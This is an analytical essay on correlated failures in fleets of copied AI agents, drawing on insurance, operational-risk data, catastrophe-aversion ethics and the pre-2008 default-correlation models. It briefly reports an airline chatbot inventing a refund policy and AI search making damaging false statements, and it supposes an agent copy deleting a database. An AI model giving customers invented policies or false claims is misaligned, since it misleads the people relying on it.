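Real common causes probably vary in reach. A broken spreadsheet tool might affect a dozen copies and a bad model update nearly all of them. As an invented example, suppose that a shared fault occurs about every ten days. One fault in 10 reaches at least 10 copies, one in 100 reaches at least 100, and so on up to the whole fleet. The average is still about one failure a day, but the daily losses now look like this:

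| Loss in one day | Copies that fail | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| $30,000 or more | 10 or more | about 3 months |
| $300,000 or more | 100 or more | 2.7 years |
| $3 million or more | 1,000 or more | 27 years |
| $30 million | all 10,000 | about 270 years |

This is a power law with an exponent of 1, up to a limit that depends on the size of the fleet. Faults that reach 1,000 copies or more account for a third of the long-run cost, yet a ten-year record has a 69 percent chance of containing none. An operator who budgets from such a record will probably set aside far too little. Adding copies raises the limit, so a fleet ten times larger could lose $300 million in a day.

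Albrecher and Beirlant describe catastrophe reinsurance, which treats all the claims from one event as a single claim. If one event causes 10,000 customers to lose $3,000 each, a contract that covers only the part of each claim above $50,000 pays nothing, but one that covers the part of the event's $30 million total between $1 million and $21 million pays $20 million.

Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, apply similar reasoning to insuring AI agents. In their model, a common failure, such as a faulty model update, strikes with probability q and changes the average loss per policy from I to S. As the insurer adds policies, the variance of the average loss approaches

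q(1 − q)(S − I)².

The formula no longer includes the number of policies, so adding more policies doesn't remove this variation, just as adding more correlated copies to a fleet doesn't. Xu and colleagues conclude that insurers need something besides careful pricing, such as payment limits, exclusions, reinsurance or a government backstop.

Insurers cover hurricanes, which also hit many policyholders at once. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) identifies two features that make this possible. An outside event triggers the losses, and their severity rises with something measurable, such as wind speed. A flaw in a widely used model may have neither feature, because it can cause losses without an outside event and nobody has a scale for its severity. The closest comparison is a failure in widely used software. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, estimates of US losses from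 the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, which followed a faulty update to one company's security software, run to tens of billions of dollars. The same report finds that three providers account for more than 80 percent of deployments of leading AI models.

### Loss data from computer security and banking

The closest fields with long loss records are cyber risk (losses from hacking and other computer system failures) and banks' operational risk (losses from fraud, staff mistakes and broken processes). Losses in both generally have fat tails, but estimates of how fat differ.

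Chen and Wang's review puts the exponent for cyber losses between 0.6 and 0.7. For banks, it reports a 2004 analysis of data from the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards. The exponents for eight lines of business ranged from 0.7 to 1.2. Six were below 1, but only two were clearly below 1 at 95 percent confidence. The review doesn't give the number of losses behind either set of estimates.

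*Modelling Extremal Dependence for Operational Risk by a Bipartite Graph* (2019) uses weekly losses from DIPO, an Italian database of banks' operational losses. The average tail exponent across seven event types is about 1.6, which implies a finite mean and an infinite variance.

| Type of loss | Tail exponent | Is the mean finite? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber incidents | 0.6 to 0.7 | no | Chen and Wang |
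| Banks' operational losses, Basel data | 0.7 to 1.2 | not in most business lines | Chen and Wang |
| Banks' operational losses, DIPO | about 1.6 | yes | *Modelling Extremal Dependence for Operational Risk by a Bipartite Graph* |
| Marine liability claims | about 0.9 to 1.25 | doubtful | Albrecher and Beirlant |

The two banking estimates lead to opposite conclusions about whether an average loss exists. Different banks and methods may explain some of the gap. According to the DIPO study, small samples alone should make estimates vary between categories.

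A large sample may have very few losses in its tail. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) analyses losses between 2008 and 2020, including 719 from malicious data breaches. The largest 5 percent of these would be 36 losses. If they gave a tail exponent of 0.65, the 95 percent range would be about 0.44 to 0.86. If the largest 1 percent, or seven losses, gave the same exponent, the range would be about 0.17 to 1.13. This wider range would no longer rule out a finite mean, which requires an exponent above 1.

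Even whether a power law is the right model can be uncertain. *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (2019) measures hacks since 2014 by the number of personal records exposed. A power law with an upper limit fits the large breaches well, but so does a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the size follows a bell curve. The data aren't enough to tell which is right, although only the power law with a limit has a largest possible breach. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) notes that nobody can be sure a real dataset comes from an infinite-mean distribution, even where such a model fits best.

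These fields are imperfect guides to agents that cause harm through recklessness or error. Many cyber losses come from attackers trying to do damage, which probably makes the largest ones worse. Banks' operational losses include more honest mistakes, so they are probably the better comparison. But a fleet of agents can make the same mistake in 10,000 accounts within an hour, which a bank clerk can rarely do.

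### Losses caused by AI agents

There is almost no comparable data on AI agents. Xu and colleagues say that no closed claim histories for AI agents exist yet, so they used 25,000 simulated episodes and 1,000 real records of coding agents at work. They assigned dollar losses by written rules based on assumed customers and scenarios. In this setup, stepping in before risky actions cut the average loss in the worst 5 percent of cases by 72 percent. The agents' actions were real, but the rules set the sizes of the losses, so the result can't show how large agents' actual losses are.

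In their survey *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) write that "Heavy-tailed severity is common in agentic AI settings", with most failures benign and some catastrophic. They give no citation or data for this. They also note that incident reports usually lack a count of how much the systems were used, and they decline to calculate failure rates from them. Their one original analysis of field data covers 479 occasions when self-driving test cars left autonomous mode. It counts these events but doesn't measure the damage.

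The claim also does not imply a power-law tail, because a fleet with many $10 failures and an occasional $1 million one would fit the description. The survey measures risk as the probability of a violation multiplied by the average severity. If severity had a power-law tail with an exponent of 1 or less, that average would be infinite and the formula would be useless.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), which uses a similar formula, calls safety violations a "tail phenomenon". It leaves them out of its overall reliability score because averaging could hide an agent that behaves safely 99 percent of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1 percent. This is a good reason to report severe failures separately, but it isn't evidence about how large real losses are or how often each size occurs.

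*Underwriting the Agent Economy* more cautiously reports "signs of thickening tails" and says that the distribution could become heavy-tailed if nobody works to control extreme losses. The signs are individual cases. In 2022 a chatbot for the airline Air Canada invented a refund policy, and in 2025 the solar company Wolf River Electric sued Google, alleging that false statements in AI search results had cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts. Larger record losses are weak evidence of a thicker tail, however, because the largest loss tends to grow with the number of losses even if their distribution stays the same. Large cases also attract more press coverage, and the lawsuits include harm from chatbots and search tools as well as from agents.

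The report also compares indices of AI incidents and AI use from 2023 to 2025. Incidents roughly doubled each year while use grew by about 350 percent a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80 percent over the period. According to the report, the data are too noisy and the period too short for strong conclusions. The incident index also doesn't measure how much each incident cost, so the worst incidents could become more expensive even as incidents become rarer.

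The case that agents' losses are fat-tailed therefore depends mainly on the arithmetic of common causes and on comparison with cyber and banking losses. Better records would help, but they may go out of date quickly. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that the length of tasks agents can complete without help is doubling roughly every four months, and predicts that models based on past claims will lag behind. By the time insurers have the hundreds of large losses needed to estimate the tail exponent, many of those losses will have come from agents that did shorter tasks than the agents then being insured.

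## Why harms that come all at once weigh more

The loss figures so far count each failure equally, so 10,000 failures in one day add up to the same loss as one failure a day for 10,000 days, or about 27 years. The single day may still be worse if simultaneous harms do further damage that scattered ones don't, which is a question of fact. Some people would also think the single day worse even if the total damage were the same, a value judgement known as disaster aversion or catastrophe aversion.

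### A repair team that fixes 20 failures a day

Suppose the operator of the example fleet has a team that can repair 20 failures a day. If the 10,000 copies fail independently, at an average of one failure a day across the fleet, the team repairs each failure on the day it happens and has 95 percent of its time to spare. If every copy fails once on the same day, the team needs 500 days to repair them all.

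| Failures in one day | Days to repair them all | Average wait per customer | Total days of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 1 day | 20 |
| 100 | 5 | 3 days | 300 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 26 days | 25,500 |
| 10,000 | 500 | 251 days | 2.5 million |

Above 20 simultaneous failures, ten times as many failures cause roughly 100 times as much waiting, because ten times as many customers each wait about ten times as long. In the steady trickle, 10,000 customers wait a total of 10,000 days. If each failure does $3,000 of damage and each day of waiting costs the customer another $100, the trickle costs $31 million over 27 years and the mass failure costs $280 million.

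The example assumes that every repair takes the same labour, which may overstate the backlog after a mass failure, because failures with a shared cause may have a shared remedy. If one faulty update cancelled 10,000 orders, a single script might restore 95 percent of them, leaving the team 500 repairs and 25 days of work. Independent failures usually each need a separate diagnosis. The size of the backlog therefore depends on whether the damage is uniform enough to undo in bulk, and also on how easily it can be reversed, since a payment that a stranger has already spent is harder to undo than a cancelled order.

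### Learning, outside help and points of no return

When failures are spread over time, the operator can learn from early ones and prevent some later ones. Suppose that after 1,000 failures, nearly three years in, the operator halves the failure rate by making agents ask before they delete anything. The remaining 9,000 days then bring 4,500 failures instead of 9,000. A mass failure may teach the operator just as much, but only after all 10,000 harms. If the scattered failures have unrelated causes, though, fixing one cause prevents few other failures, and the operator loses much of this advantage.

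Small failures can also warn of large ones. Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1984), in *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents*, reject formulas that calculate an accident's social cost from the number of deaths alone, partly because accidents signal future trouble. This applies strongly to copied agents because they share their flaws. If a flaw in the shared weights leads one copy to delete a database, the incident deserves more investigation than its own damage would justify.

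Recovery depends on whatever the harm left undamaged. When one copy overwrites a spreadsheet, the other copies can help rebuild it. But if those same agents do three quarters of the repair team's work, switching off the fleet after a mass failure cuts the team from 20 repairs a day to five, and clearing the backlog takes five and a half years. Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, describe the same problem for whole societies. The courts would probably not be operating after a large asteroid collision, so victims could not rely on them for compensation.

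Some losses can't be reversed once they pass a certain size. Suppose the operator has $5 million in reserve and owes $3,000 for each failure. A trickle of failures costs it about $1.1 million a year, which it might pay out of income. A mass failure costs $30 million, so the operator goes bankrupt after compensating about 1,700 customers, and the other 8,300 get nothing. Rheinberger and Treich point out that limited liability therefore weakens a firm's incentive to prevent big accidents. In the mass failure, the operator can lose at most $5 million, or $500 per failure, although each failure does $3,000 of damage.

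A large enough loss destroys the society that would otherwise have recovered from it. In an example discussed by Rheinberger and Treich, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein compares a certainty that 200 people will die with a one-in-a-million chance that 200 million will. The expected number of deaths is 200 in both cases. Sunstein argues that losing about two thirds of the US population would be far more than a million times as bad as losing 200 people, so a government should deal with the second risk first.

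### The case for counting every harm the same

Someone who gives every harm equal weight can accept all of these arguments, because long waits, bankruptcies and missed lessons are themselves harms that an analyst can add to the total. The disagreement is about whether harms that come all at once should weigh more even after those are counted.

Analysts usually give no extra weight to property damage that happens all at once. Primatech's *Understanding risk tolerance criteria* (2012), a consultancy paper on industrial safety, treats ten pumps destroyed in one accident like ten pumps destroyed separately, provided the total loss is equally likely. If losing all ten at once also stops the factory, the analyst includes the stoppage in the cost. Standard cost-benefit analysis also gives no extra weight to deaths that happen together, because it multiplies the expected number of deaths by a fixed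 value per life. Most harms caused by a reckless office agent are closer to broken pumps than to deaths.

It is sometimes better for deaths to coincide. Rheinberger and Treich quote a case from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which a family of four must fly and one of four aircraft has a hidden defect. Each person has a one-in-four chance of dying whether they fly together or separately. If each takes a different aircraft, one of them certainly dies and the other three grieve. If they fly together, they probably all live, and if they don't, nobody is left to grieve. By contrast, the US president and vice president travel separately because the country needs one of them to survive. The better choice depends on how the deaths would affect the survivors.

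Extra weight on disasters can cost lives. Suppose a safety agency can afford only one of two measures:

- One removes a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of an accident that would kill 1,000 people, saving one life a year on average.
- The other prevents two separate deaths every year.

Disaster-averse formulas commonly raise the number of deaths, N, to a power α greater than 1. An agency might have to choose between preventing an accident that has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing 1,000 people and funding a measure that saves two lives a year. Even with α = 1.2, the 1,000 deaths count as about 4,000, so the agency prevents the accident, and on average one more person dies each year than if it had chosen the other measure. If the accident would also wreck the local hospitals and kill another 2,000 patients, preventing it would save an average of three lives a year. An agency that counts every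 death equally would then prevent the accident too, because of the extra deaths and not because they happen at once. An agency that included those patients and also used α = 1.2 might be counting the same knock-on effect twice.

Disaster aversion also conflicts with fairness. Keeney (1980), in *Equity and Public Risk*, showed that a preference for sharing risk evenly between people implies a preference for more variable death tolls. For example, suppose one policy is certain to kill one particular person in a group of 100, while another gives each of the 100 an independent 1 percent chance of dying. Both cause one death on average. The second shares the risk evenly but has a 26 percent chance of killing two or more people, so a disaster-averse planner prefers the first. Rheinberger and Treich note that Keeney's proof assumes the individual risks are independent, so it doesn't directly cover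 harms with a common cause.

Equal weighting is hardest to accept when the loss is total. If a catastrophe would at worst destroy everything a society values, maximising expected utility never justifies giving up more than 0.1 percent of that value to remove a 1-in-1,000 chance of it. Ayres and Sandilya (1986), in *Catastrophe avoidance and risk aversion*, calculate such ceilings and treat them as a weakness of the method. Someone who wants to give up more than the ceiling must either dispute the probability or hold that total loss matters in a way that averages leave out. Accident data can't settle whether total loss matters in that way.

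### Surveys of public attitudes

In the surveys that Rheinberger and Treich review, people mostly preferred the riskier, more bunched outcome. Of the 19 results in their table, 13 showed this preference, three showed disaster aversion and three were mixed. Safety officials, however, have often assumed that the public is disaster averse. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission wrote that the public seemed to accept a much greater toll from many small accidents than from rare, severe ones.

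In a 1995 survey, 222 people considered the claim that 25 to 30 deaths in one London Underground accident are worse than the same number in separate accidents. 20 percent agreed, and 67 percent thought the separate accidents were worse. 23 percent preferred to spend a safety budget on reducing large accidents.

Wording can reverse people's preferences. In an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, participants chose how to respond to a disease threatening 600 people. When the choice was between saving 200 for certain and a one-third chance of saving everyone, 72 percent took the certain option. When the same options were described as 400 certain deaths and a one-third chance of no deaths, 78 percent took the gamble.

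Participants may also have considered fairness or blame. In one study, participants said that a planner should be held responsible for repeated small accidents, but they regarded rare large ones as random. That reasoning would hardly excuse an operator who sent a faulty update to 10,000 copies at once.

Three results in the table fit the officials' assumption better. *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results* (Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott, 1982) found that most people preferred one certain death to 100 independent risks of 1 in 100. In a later replication, though, 42 of 53 people chose the independent risks. The other two results are from a study of deaths from power generation, including nuclear accidents, and a study of 22 senior French administrators. Momal's *Estimating Farmer's risk aversion*, which is not in the table, also found signs of disaster aversion among a panel of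 nuclear safety professionals. But in a Swedish traffic survey, about 40 percent of public administrators wanted to prevent large accidents first, about 40 percent small ones, and the rest had no preference.

These surveys provide evidence about the value judgement but little about the facts. The choices were hypothetical, most involved fewer than 1,000 people, and participants usually considered the deaths in isolation. Nobody asked them to imagine full hospitals or a 500-day repair queue. Someone could prefer the single Underground accident in the survey and, without contradiction, fear a mass failure that overwhelms everyone who could help.

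### Limits on frequency and number of deaths

Several European regulators write a view about large accidents into frequency-number limits, or FN limits. On the chart, N is a number of deaths and F(N) is the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a textbook chapter, defines the limit by a base point C and a slope α:

F(N) ≤ C / N^α.

With a slope of 1, accidents that kill ten times as many people must be ten times rarer, which engineers call risk neutral. With a slope of 2, they must be 100 times rarer. The usual justification for the steeper slope is public aversion to large death tolls, but most of the surveys did not find this aversion.

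In its 2001 document *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, the UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, says the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE also sets a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year on the risk of death for any individual member of the public, but a plant can meet that limit and still exceed the 50-death criterion. Suppose 5,000 people live near a plant that has a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of an explosion killing 50 of them. Each resident's risk is only 1 in 100,000 a year, yet the explosion is five times as frequent as the 50-death criterion allows.

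The figure came from a political decision about the industrial sites at Canvey Island on the Thames. Parliament discussed the sites, and after improvements ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable. HSE warns that the criterion may not be valid for very different dangers, such as a burst dam or a crush in a stadium, so nobody could simply apply it to software.

*Flood risk evaluation*, a course chapter, gives the Dutch rule for industrial installations as C = 1/1,000 with a slope of 2. The table compares this rule with a line of slope 1 through the UK point. Only the 50-death figure in the UK column comes from HSE.

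| Deaths in one accident | UK point extended with slope 1 | Dutch rule, slope 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 1,000 a year | 1 in 100,000 a year |
| 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 2.5 million |
| 100 or more | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 billion |

TÜV Rheinland's *Societal risk criteria*, an article by a safety consultancy, calls the Dutch rule so restrictive that its merits are questionable. The Netherlands applies the principle to factories but not to flood defences, where cost-benefit analyses count deaths linearly, according to the thesis *How safe is safe enough?*. British practice is less strict than the word "intolerable" suggests. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, for sites with major accident hazards, gives a policy of not enforcing reductions in purely societal risks, which arise only from the number of people exposed.

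*What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* (Evans and Verlander, 1997) objects that such limits are inconsistent and can lead to unreasonable conclusions, because a system fails if it crosses the line at any point, however safe it is elsewhere. Under the slope-1 line in the table, a plant whose only possible accident kills 50 people once in 4,000 years would fail, with an average of 0.0125 deaths a year. A plant that kills 50 people once in 5,000 years and ten people once in 1,250 years would pass, though its average is higher, at 0.018. Evans and Verlander would instead choose the option with the lowest expected harm, which still lets a society give large accidents more weight.

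An operator could draw the same chart for a fleet, replacing deaths with copies that fail in one day. A slope of 2 would then make sense even without disaster aversion, because once failures exceed the repair team's capacity, total waiting time grows with the square of their number. With that slope, large and small events contribute roughly similar amounts of waiting. The invented fleet from the discussion of fat-tailed losses, with a shared fault every ten days, follows a slope of 1 and loses all 10,000 copies about once in 270 years. With the same fault rate, a slope of 2 would allow that only once in 2.7 million years. No record of past operation could confirm so low a rate, so the operator would have to limit how many copies a single fault can reach or find a way to repair thousands of failures together.

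## Default correlation in finance before 2008

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks and credit rating agencies had to estimate how often many borrowers would default together. The worst day for a fleet of AI agents similarly depends on how often many copies fail together. The banks and rating agencies had a respected mathematical model and far more data than anyone has on AI agents, but they built a market worth trillions of dollars on estimates that were badly wrong.

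### Pools and tranches

A borrower defaults when it fails to repay a loan or bond. A bank can pool many loans and sell investors claims on the repayments. In structured finance, the bank ranks these claims in layers called tranches. The junior tranche takes the first losses, and the senior tranche loses nothing until losses have wiped out every tranche below it.

Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2009), in *The Economics of Structured Finance*, start with a pool of two bonds. Each bond has a 10 percent chance of defaulting and paying nothing, and otherwise pays $1. The junior tranche loses its dollar if either bond defaults, and the senior tranche only if both do. If the defaults are independent, the senior tranche fails 1 percent of the time. If they are perfectly correlated, it fails 10 percent of the time and is no safer than a single bond. Correlation changes how the pool's average loss is divided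 between the tranches, but not the size of that loss. With three independent bonds, the most senior tranche fails only if all three default, which happens 0.1 percent of the time.

Their larger example has 100 bonds, each with a 5 percent chance of defaulting within five years. Investors recover half the value of a defaulted bond, and the senior tranche loses money only if the pool loses more than 12 percent, which takes more than 24 defaults. The chance of that is less than 1 in 10 billion if the bonds default independently and 1 in 20 if they always default together.

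A rating agency grades such securities by how likely they are to default. AAA is the top grade, and anything below the BBB grades is "junk". Coval and colleagues calculated how the senior tranche's rating would change if one assumption turned out to be wrong:

| Correlation between bonds | Chance that a bond defaults | Senior tranche's rating |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 5% | AAA |
| 0.40 | 5% | A range |
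| 0.60 | 5% | BBB range |
| 0.80 | 5% | BB |
| 0.20 | 7.5% | AAA |
| 0.20 | 10% | A range |
| 0.20 | 12.5% | BBB range |

Doubling the default rate lowers the rating about as much as doubling the correlation. But an analyst who knows the default rate exactly can still misjudge the senior tranche's risk of loss by many orders of magnitude if they get the correlation wrong.

Banks also pooled the middle tranches of many pools and divided the new pool into tranches again, which magnified any error in the assumed default rate or correlation. In the simulation by Coval and colleagues, the middle tranche of such a repackaged pool is rated AAA when the bonds' default rate is 5 percent and their correlation is 0.20. Raising only the default rate to 7.5 percent lowers the rating to the BBB range, and raising only the correlation to 0.40 lowers it to the B range, well into junk.

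### Vasicek's one-factor model

The probability theorist Oldrich Vasicek worked out the best-known model of joint default between 1987 and 1991, and later published it as *The Distribution of Loan Portfolio Value* (Vasicek, 2002). He gives each borrower a score:

X = √ρ × Y + √(1 − ρ) × Z.

Y is a factor that all borrowers share, such as the state of the economy, and Z is the borrower's own luck. Both follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The correlation between any two borrowers' scores is ρ (rho), which lies between 0 and 1. A borrower defaults if its score falls below a threshold c, chosen to give the correct average default rate. For a rate of 1 percent, c is −2.326.

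Once Y is known, only separate luck remains, so defaults are independent. Each borrower then defaults with probability

p(Y) = N((c − √ρ × Y) / √(1 − ρ)),

where N(x) is the share of the bell curve below x. In a very large pool, the share of loans that default is almost exactly p(Y). This is a mixture model like those described earlier for fleets, with the economy setting each year's risk.

The worst year in 1,000 has a Y of about −3.09. With a 1 percent default rate and ρ = 0.05, the top of the fraction is −2.326 + 0.224 × 3.09 = −1.635. Dividing by 0.975 gives −1.68, and 4.7 percent of the bell curve lies below that. With ρ = 0.20, the same steps give −0.944, then −1.06, and 14.6 percent of loans default. The other columns follow in the same way:

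| | Middling year | 1-in-10 bad year | 1-in-100 bad year | 1-in-1,000 bad year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ρ = 0.05 | 0.85% | 1.8% | 3.2% | 4.7% |
| ρ = 0.20 | 0.46% | 2.5% | 7.5% | 14.6% |

Both pools have a long-run average default rate of 1 percent. The more correlated pool has fewer defaults in a typical year, so it looks safer most of the time.

The ρ in this model is larger than the pairwise error correlation r used earlier for fleets, which compares the failures themselves. At a 1 percent default rate, a ρ of 0.20 corresponds to an r of only about 0.024, and a ρ of 0.05 to about 0.004. (The correlations that Coval and colleagues use are on another scale again, so the two tables can't be compared.)

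Vasicek also showed that a normal distribution of total losses can understate the capital a lender needs. For a large pool with a 1 percent default rate and a ρ of 0.4, a lender that wants to survive all but one year in 1,000 needs capital equal to 11.0 standard deviations of loss under his model, compared with 3.1 under a normal distribution. According to *Dynamic Loan Losses Estimation and Implications* (2015), the Basel II rules set banks' required capital with formulas based on his distribution.

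### Li's Gaussian copula

Vasicek's model describes whether borrowers default within one period, but not when. David X. Li, who had trained as an actuary and statistician, modelled the timing. *‘The Formula That Killed Wall Street’* (MacKenzie and Spears, 2014) traces his idea to research on joint annuities, which pay out until both members of a couple have died. One spouse's death can raise the other's risk of dying, and actuaries had modelled this "broken heart" effect with copulas.

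A copula is a function that joins separate probability distributions into a joint one without changing any of them. Li (2000), in *On Default Correlation*, first estimated from market prices how long each company was likely to survive before defaulting. He then linked the companies' survival times with a Gaussian copula, which uses the correlation structure of a multivariate bell curve. The simulation has three steps:

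1. Draw one bell-curve score for each company, with a chosen correlation between the scores.
2. Convert each score into a percentile, so that a score of −2.326 becomes the first percentile.
3. Read the company's default date off its own survival curve at that percentile.

Li's example is a contract that pays $1 if any of five equally risky companies defaults within two years. It is worth about 58 cents if the companies default independently and 16 cents if they always default together.

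David Li acknowledged that borrowers' individual survival curves don't determine how likely they are to default together, and wrote that the problem "has no unique solution". The Gaussian copula was one choice among several, but it was already implicit in CreditMetrics, a widely used risk system that J.P. Morgan had released in 1997, and it was easy to simulate with standard software.

The drawback of the Gaussian copula is that it has no tail dependence, a measure of whether extreme outcomes occur together. Two borrowers have tail dependence if the chance that one has an outcome in its worst 1 percent, given that the other does, approaches a number above zero as the cutoff shrinks to 0.1 percent, 0.01 percent and so on. With a Gaussian copula, that chance shrinks to zero for any correlation below 1.

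Li's paper also describes a mixture copula, in which two borrowers are independent with some probability and otherwise move in lockstep. The table compares a Gaussian copula with a correlation of 0.5 and a mixture with a 25 percent chance of lockstep. Each percentage is the chance that, if one borrower has an extreme outcome, a second borrower has an equally extreme one.

| First borrower's outcome | Gaussian copula | Mixture copula |
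|---|---|---|
| Worst 1 in 10 | 32.4% | 32.5% |
| Worst 1 in 100 | 12.9% | 25.8% |
| Worst 1 in 1,000 | 5.4% | 25.1% |
| Worst 1 in 10,000 | 2.3% | 25.0% |

Someone with data only on the worst tenth of outcomes could not tell these copulas apart. But at the 1-in-10,000 level, the mixture makes joint failure about 11 times as likely.

The Gaussian figure falls because a very low score nearly always needs bad luck as well as a bad economy. With a correlation of 0.5, a borrower with average luck has a score in its worst 1 in 10,000 only if the economy, Y, is below −5.3, which happens less than once in 10 million years. A milder slump combined with terrible luck is far more likely, and the second borrower doesn't share that luck.

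The choice of copula matters even for moderately bad outcomes. In GlobalCapital's *Copulas in Finance*, a trade-press article, changing the copula in a two-asset portfolio moves the return at the 5 percent level from about −20 to −23. The worst result comes from the Clayton copula, which has tail dependence on the downside. Das and Geng, in *Correlated Default Processes*, looked for tail dependence in the default risk of more than 600 corporate issuers from 1987 to 2000. They judged models by both their extreme behaviour and their overall level of correlation.

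### Estimating the correlation

Vasicek had almost no data on correlation when he built his model, according to MacKenzie and Spears. Estimating it was still difficult 20 years later.

One approach estimates correlation from how much the default rate varies from year to year, since wider swings imply more correlation. This only works if the record includes bad years. In Vasicek's model with a 1 percent default rate and ρ = 0.20, about 46 percent of all defaults happen in the worst tenth of years, and a ten-year record has a 35 percent chance of containing none of those years. An analyst using such a record would underestimate both the default rate, at about 0.6 percent, and the correlation, at well below 0.20.

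Many analysts instead used the correlation between companies' share prices, which is easy to observe. In *‘A device for being able to book P&L’*, MacKenzie and Spears (2014) quote a textbook's judgement that there was "no theoretical justification" for this. From 2003–04, traders could buy and sell standardised tranches, and they ran the Gaussian model backwards to find the correlation that matched each market price. If the model were right, every tranche of a pool would give the same correlation. But the safest tranche always needed a higher correlation than the middle tranches. Traders called this pattern the correlation skew and adjusted the model to fit it. Because most of the market priced with the same model and similar inputs, agreement between the model and prices was weak evidence that either was right.

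Defaults can also cluster for reasons that are missing from the data. In *Common Failings* (2007), Das, Duffie and two colleagues tested whether US companies' defaults between 1979 and 2004 were linked only through the measured factors that determined each company's risk. They found some evidence of more clustering than those factors would produce. One company's default may have harmed others, or the companies may have shared an unmeasured risk. *Models for Default Correlation*, a set of university lecture slides, argues that models in which only the companies' risk levels move together can't produce realistic amounts of dependence between defaults. Models of contagion have a better rationale but are hard to fit to data.

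### The agencies' assumptions and the ratings

By 2006 many of the pools contained mortgage-backed securities, which were tranches of earlier pools of home loans. Many of these loans were subprime, made to borrowers with poor credit records. At the rating agencies, one team rated the mortgage securities, and another used those ratings to assess the new pools, with methods designed for company debt.

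The second team had very little data on how mortgage securities defaulted together, so it set correlations largely by judgement. When Standard & Poor's introduced its model in 2001, it used a correlation of 0.3 for securities backed by the same type of loan, the same figure as for two companies in one industry. But mortgage securities in a pool are often backed by loans from the same regions and years, and a national fall in house prices affects all of them.

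Subprime records went back only to the 1990s, and since then house prices had risen almost continuously, with one fairly mild recession. Coval and colleagues quote the investor Robert Rodriguez's account of a March 2007 call with the rating agency Fitch. Fitch's staff said their model relied on house prices rising by a few percent a year. They said that if prices fell by 1 to 2 percent a year for an extended period, the model would "break down completely" and the damage might reach tranches rated AA or AAA.

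When house prices fell, rating agencies downgraded many structured products. By mid-2007 the United States had 37,000 structured finance issues with the top rating. About 60 percent of structured products worldwide were AAA, compared with less than 1 percent of corporate issues. During 2007 Moody's downgraded 31 percent of the tranches it had rated in pools of asset-backed securities, including 14 percent of those that had started at AAA. Of 30 AAA tranches from such pools that Merrill Lynch underwrote in 2007, 27 fell to junk. On Fitch's historical scale for corporate bonds, the ten-year chance of default is 0.19 percent at AAA and about 10 percent at the best junk grade.

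These figures count downgrades, not defaults, and stop in mid-2008, so they don't show how much AAA investors eventually lost. Losses at individual firms give some idea of the scale. MacKenzie and Spears report that pools of asset-backed securities cost Citigroup $34 billion, the insurer AIG $33 billion, Merrill Lynch $26 billion and UBS $22 billion.

It is hard to say how much of this was due to correlation. Coval and colleagues list several errors that hurt investors: underestimating the default rate, underestimating the correlation, and overestimating what a pool would recover from defaulted loans. Falling house prices affected all three. If the agencies had given a national fall in prices a realistic probability, their estimates of the default rate and the correlation would both have been higher.

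### The case for the formula

In *Recipe for Disaster*, the journalist Felix Salmon (2009) wrote that Li's copula would go down in history as instrumental in causing the losses, and that its users had largely ignored warnings about its limits.

MacKenzie and Spears disagree, based on 114 interviews with people in the industry. Eight of their interviews with the specialists who built and used the models took place before the crisis, so hindsight could not have shaped them. Five of these eight specialists gave an opinion of the Gaussian copula. Four were critical, and the fifth, who came closest to defending it, still said that it "doesn't have fat tails".

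Bank staff kept using the standard model of default correlation because their employers' routines depended on it. A trader who sold a ten-year deal wanted the expected profit to count towards that year's bonus. Accountants allowed this only if they trusted the valuation, and they trusted the model that everyone else used. Risk managers used the same model to check whether a trader had offset the risks of a deal. A trader with a better model could have appeared to lose money for years, because prices still followed the standard one.

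The largest losses came from outside the banks' derivatives departments, where the specialists worked. Those departments lost large sums, but not enough to bring down a bank. The rating agencies mostly used one-period models like CreditMetrics, and Standard & Poor's adopted a version of Li's approach only in December 2005. Banks could download the agencies' software and test a pool before submitting it. Two interviewees described using optimisation programs to find the highest-yielding securities that would still earn a large AAA tranche. Such a search tends to find the assets whose risk the model most underestimates.

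This is a convincing defence of Li and the people who built the models, but a weaker defence of relying on a correlation. MacKenzie and Spears count the agencies' modest correlations and low default probabilities among the causes, because these made it profitable to search for weak assets. A copula with tail dependence would have helped, but it would still have had to be estimated from the same calm years. Knowing the model's limits didn't protect people, because their pay and their colleagues' procedures depended on using it.

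### Lessons for fleets of agents

An operator can easily make the same mistake of relying on calm years. The mixed fleet described earlier would probably go ten years without a mass failure. If its operator fitted Vasicek's model to those ten years, the estimated correlation would be about zero.

A single correlation can mislead even when it is estimated well, because copies may behave like the mixture copula, failing separately on ordinary work and together on one unusual input. Chen's test of 67 language models showed that the Gaussian copula understates their joint failures too. An insurer that covers only a fleet's losses above a high threshold is in much the same position as a senior investor. It might estimate the average loss correctly and still charge a tiny fraction of the right price.

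If a company picks the agent version or the tasks that give the most output while still passing a fixed safety test, it may select for failures that the test misses, just as the banks' searches selected for risks that the ratings missed.

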